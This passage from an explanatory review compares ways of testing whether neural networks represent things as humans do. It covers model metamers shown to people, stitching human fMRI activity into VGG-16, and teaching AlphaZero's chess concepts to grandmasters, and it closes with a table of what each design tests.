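In the two-bit example, a network that keeps only the faint pattern produces metamers with the original pattern but an arbitrary shape. A person asked to name the original shape would be right half the time. If the network kept the shape instead, the person would always be right.

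For all ten image classifiers in the main experiments, people recognised fewer metamers from deeper layers, and their accuracy was close to chance at the latest layers. The networks still gave these images the same labels as the original photographs. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise, and people's answers showed no reliable pattern. The same decline appeared in two networks trained to recognise spoken words, in self-supervised networks, and in networks trained to rely less on texture.

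At the time of the experiments, four of the first five classifiers ranked among the top 11 on a benchmark for predicting activity in the primate visual system. The benchmark gives separate scores for four visual areas of the brain. Across 26 vision networks, none of these four scores correlated significantly with how well people recognised metamers from the layer that best matched the corresponding area. So brain recordings may support the claim that networks and people share some features, but a network that predicts brain activity well can still be insensitive to changes that people consider important.

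Adversarial training made the metamers of every vision network tested easier for people to recognise, though never as easy as natural images. Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to other networks. When other networks recognised a layer's metamers, people tended to recognise them too. Much of what separates a network from people therefore also separates it from other networks, which supports the idea that widely shared features are more humanlike. The evidence is indirect, though, because the study averaged scores over whole layers and did not test particular features.

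A network can pass this test without being humanlike. As Feather and colleagues point out, a network that copied its input would pass, because it would discard nothing and its metamers would look like the original photographs. A network that kept both the shape and the faint pattern would also pass, even if its answers depended entirely on the pattern. Detecting that network would require images that a person represents identically, but nobody has enough access to a living brain to generate them this way. *MAME* describes a search for metamers guided by people's perceptual feedback, which might help make such a test possible.

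As in the stitching test, a failure may occur partly because the generated images are unnatural. When Feather and colleagues made the search favour smooth images, people recognised more of the metamers, but adversarial training helped more. The choice of images therefore explains some of the failure, but probably not most of it.

### Brain activity as the sender

In *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, Sexton and Love (2022) ran what amounts to a stitching experiment with a human brain as the sender and VGG-16 as the receiver. They used two existing fMRI datasets of people looking at ImageNet photographs, one with 1,200 photographs in 150 categories and the other with 1,916 in 958.

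Let $r(x)$ be the activity that photograph $x$ causes in one region of a person's brain, $g_{\le j}$ the network's early layers and $g_{>j}$ its later ones. The experimenters fitted a matrix $W$ by minimising the average of

$$\lVert W r(x)-g_{\le j}(x)\rVert^2$$

and then, for photographs left out of the fitting, computed the network's answer from brain activity alone:

$$g_{>j}(W r(x))$$

This is direct matching. Task loss matching gave a similar pattern of results with lower accuracy.

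When given activity from visual regions throughout the brain, the network chose the right category more often than chance. Activity from the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process what the eyes see, gave the best results when fed into a late layer of the network. Sexton and Love suggest that later brain regions send information about categories back to earlier ones, and recordings from macaques support this. Ordinary classifiers trained directly on the fMRI data did no better than chance, so the result depended on the network's later layers.

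Smith and colleagues' objection, that a stitching layer may simply pair clusters of activations with the right answers, does not apply well to this experiment. The main version of $W$ never used the category labels, and the method also worked for categories left out of the fitting. A map fitted without any pictures of horses could still lead the network to answer "horse" when a person looked at a picture of one.

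The experiment shows that human brain activity and the network's late representations are partly compatible. Sexton and Love measured how often the network gave a category a higher probability for a photograph from that category than for a photograph from another. Guessing would score 50%, so a score of 60%, for example, would be well above chance but would still mean a large stitching penalty. The penalty is also hard to interpret because fMRI is a noisy and indirect record of what neurons do, so some of it might come from the scanner rather than from a difference between the brain and the network.

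The stitch also tests compatibility in only one direction, from brain to network. A perfect result would show that the brain supplies what the network's later layers need for this task, but not that the network represents what people need for their own tasks. Testing that with a stitch would require feeding the network's activations into a person's visual cortex.

Success in both directions would still not show that people can label the features involved, because the participants only looked at photographs and the network did the classifying. Brains also contain information that people can't report. If the faint pixel pattern left a trace in a person's visual cortex without the person noticing, the network could classify perfectly from that trace, yet the person could neither name the pattern nor point it out. Evidence that people can label a concept has to come from something they do with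 it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or advice, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people don't yet use and tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one can pass on to another person or program to help with a task.

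AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the experimenters compared the continuation it preferred with inferior ones it had considered. They looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activations that distinguishes them at every step $t$:

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for all } t$$

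Here $z_t^{+}$ stands for the activations along the preferred continuation and $z_t^{-}$ for those along an inferior one. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of $v$ leaves most of its entries at zero, so the concept is as simple as possible. The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something.

Most of these directions were useless for teaching. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the moves associated with a concept, trained it on example positions, and tested it on new ones. This filter removed 97.6% of the directions. A second filter kept a concept only if positions from AlphaZero's games could account for it better than positions from human games could. It removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original directions.

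Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The numbers of puzzles in the table are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
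|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

All four grandmasters improved, one of them by a single puzzle. The study had no comparison group of players who learned from random AlphaZero positions, although Schut and colleagues ran that control for the student network. The grandmasters may therefore have picked up AlphaZero's general style rather than the particular concepts, or the second set of puzzles may have been easier. But the scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

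One of the concepts involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. Some of the ideas in it were familiar, such as using a bishop to provoke a weakening pawn move, but AlphaZero seemed to combine them in a new way, in one line by giving up its queen for a long-term advantage.

A test of existing judgements, such as the odd-one-out task, would miss a concept that nobody uses yet, even if people could learn to use it. The chess study suggests that people, or at least some of the best players in the world, can learn some such concepts.

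A person can learn to use a concept without being able to label it. For example, a chess player can find the right move by feel without being able to say what it has in common with the last one. Schut and colleagues tested whether players found good moves. Every puzzle was an example of a concept, so players never had to decide whether a concept was present.

One could test whether people can label a concept by showing the players new positions, some with a strong response along $v$ and some without, and asking them to sort the two kinds. To pass, the players would need to agree with one another and with the network's activations. The experimenters' own descriptions of the concepts, and the links they found to named ideas such as "space", suggest that at least partial labels are possible.

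AlphaZero's choices were also treated as the correct answers. This is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero is a proven expert. But if a system might be wrong, a supervisor who learned to reproduce its choices would only have learned to agree with it. Checking the system requires some evidence from another source.

### What each design tests

The table compares these designs with the two kinds of stitching between networks. Interchangeability means that one system can use the other's representation. "Partly" means that a design provides some evidence but leaves out a necessary step.

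| Design | Interchangeability | Shared cues | Shared invariances | Human concepts | Labelable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stitching | yes, between networks | no | no | no | no |
| Stitching with identically represented inputs | yes, between networks | partly | yes, one direction at a time | no | no |
| Odd-one-out judgements | no | partly, by comparing dimensions | no | yes, for the objects shown | partly: people name dimensions |
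| Metamers shown to people | no | partly | yes, whether people ignore what the network ignores | partly: people recognise categories | no |
| Brain activity as the sender | yes, from brain to network | no | no | no | no |
| Teaching concepts to people | no | no | no | partly: first attempts show what people already use | partly: people use concepts but do not have to identify them |
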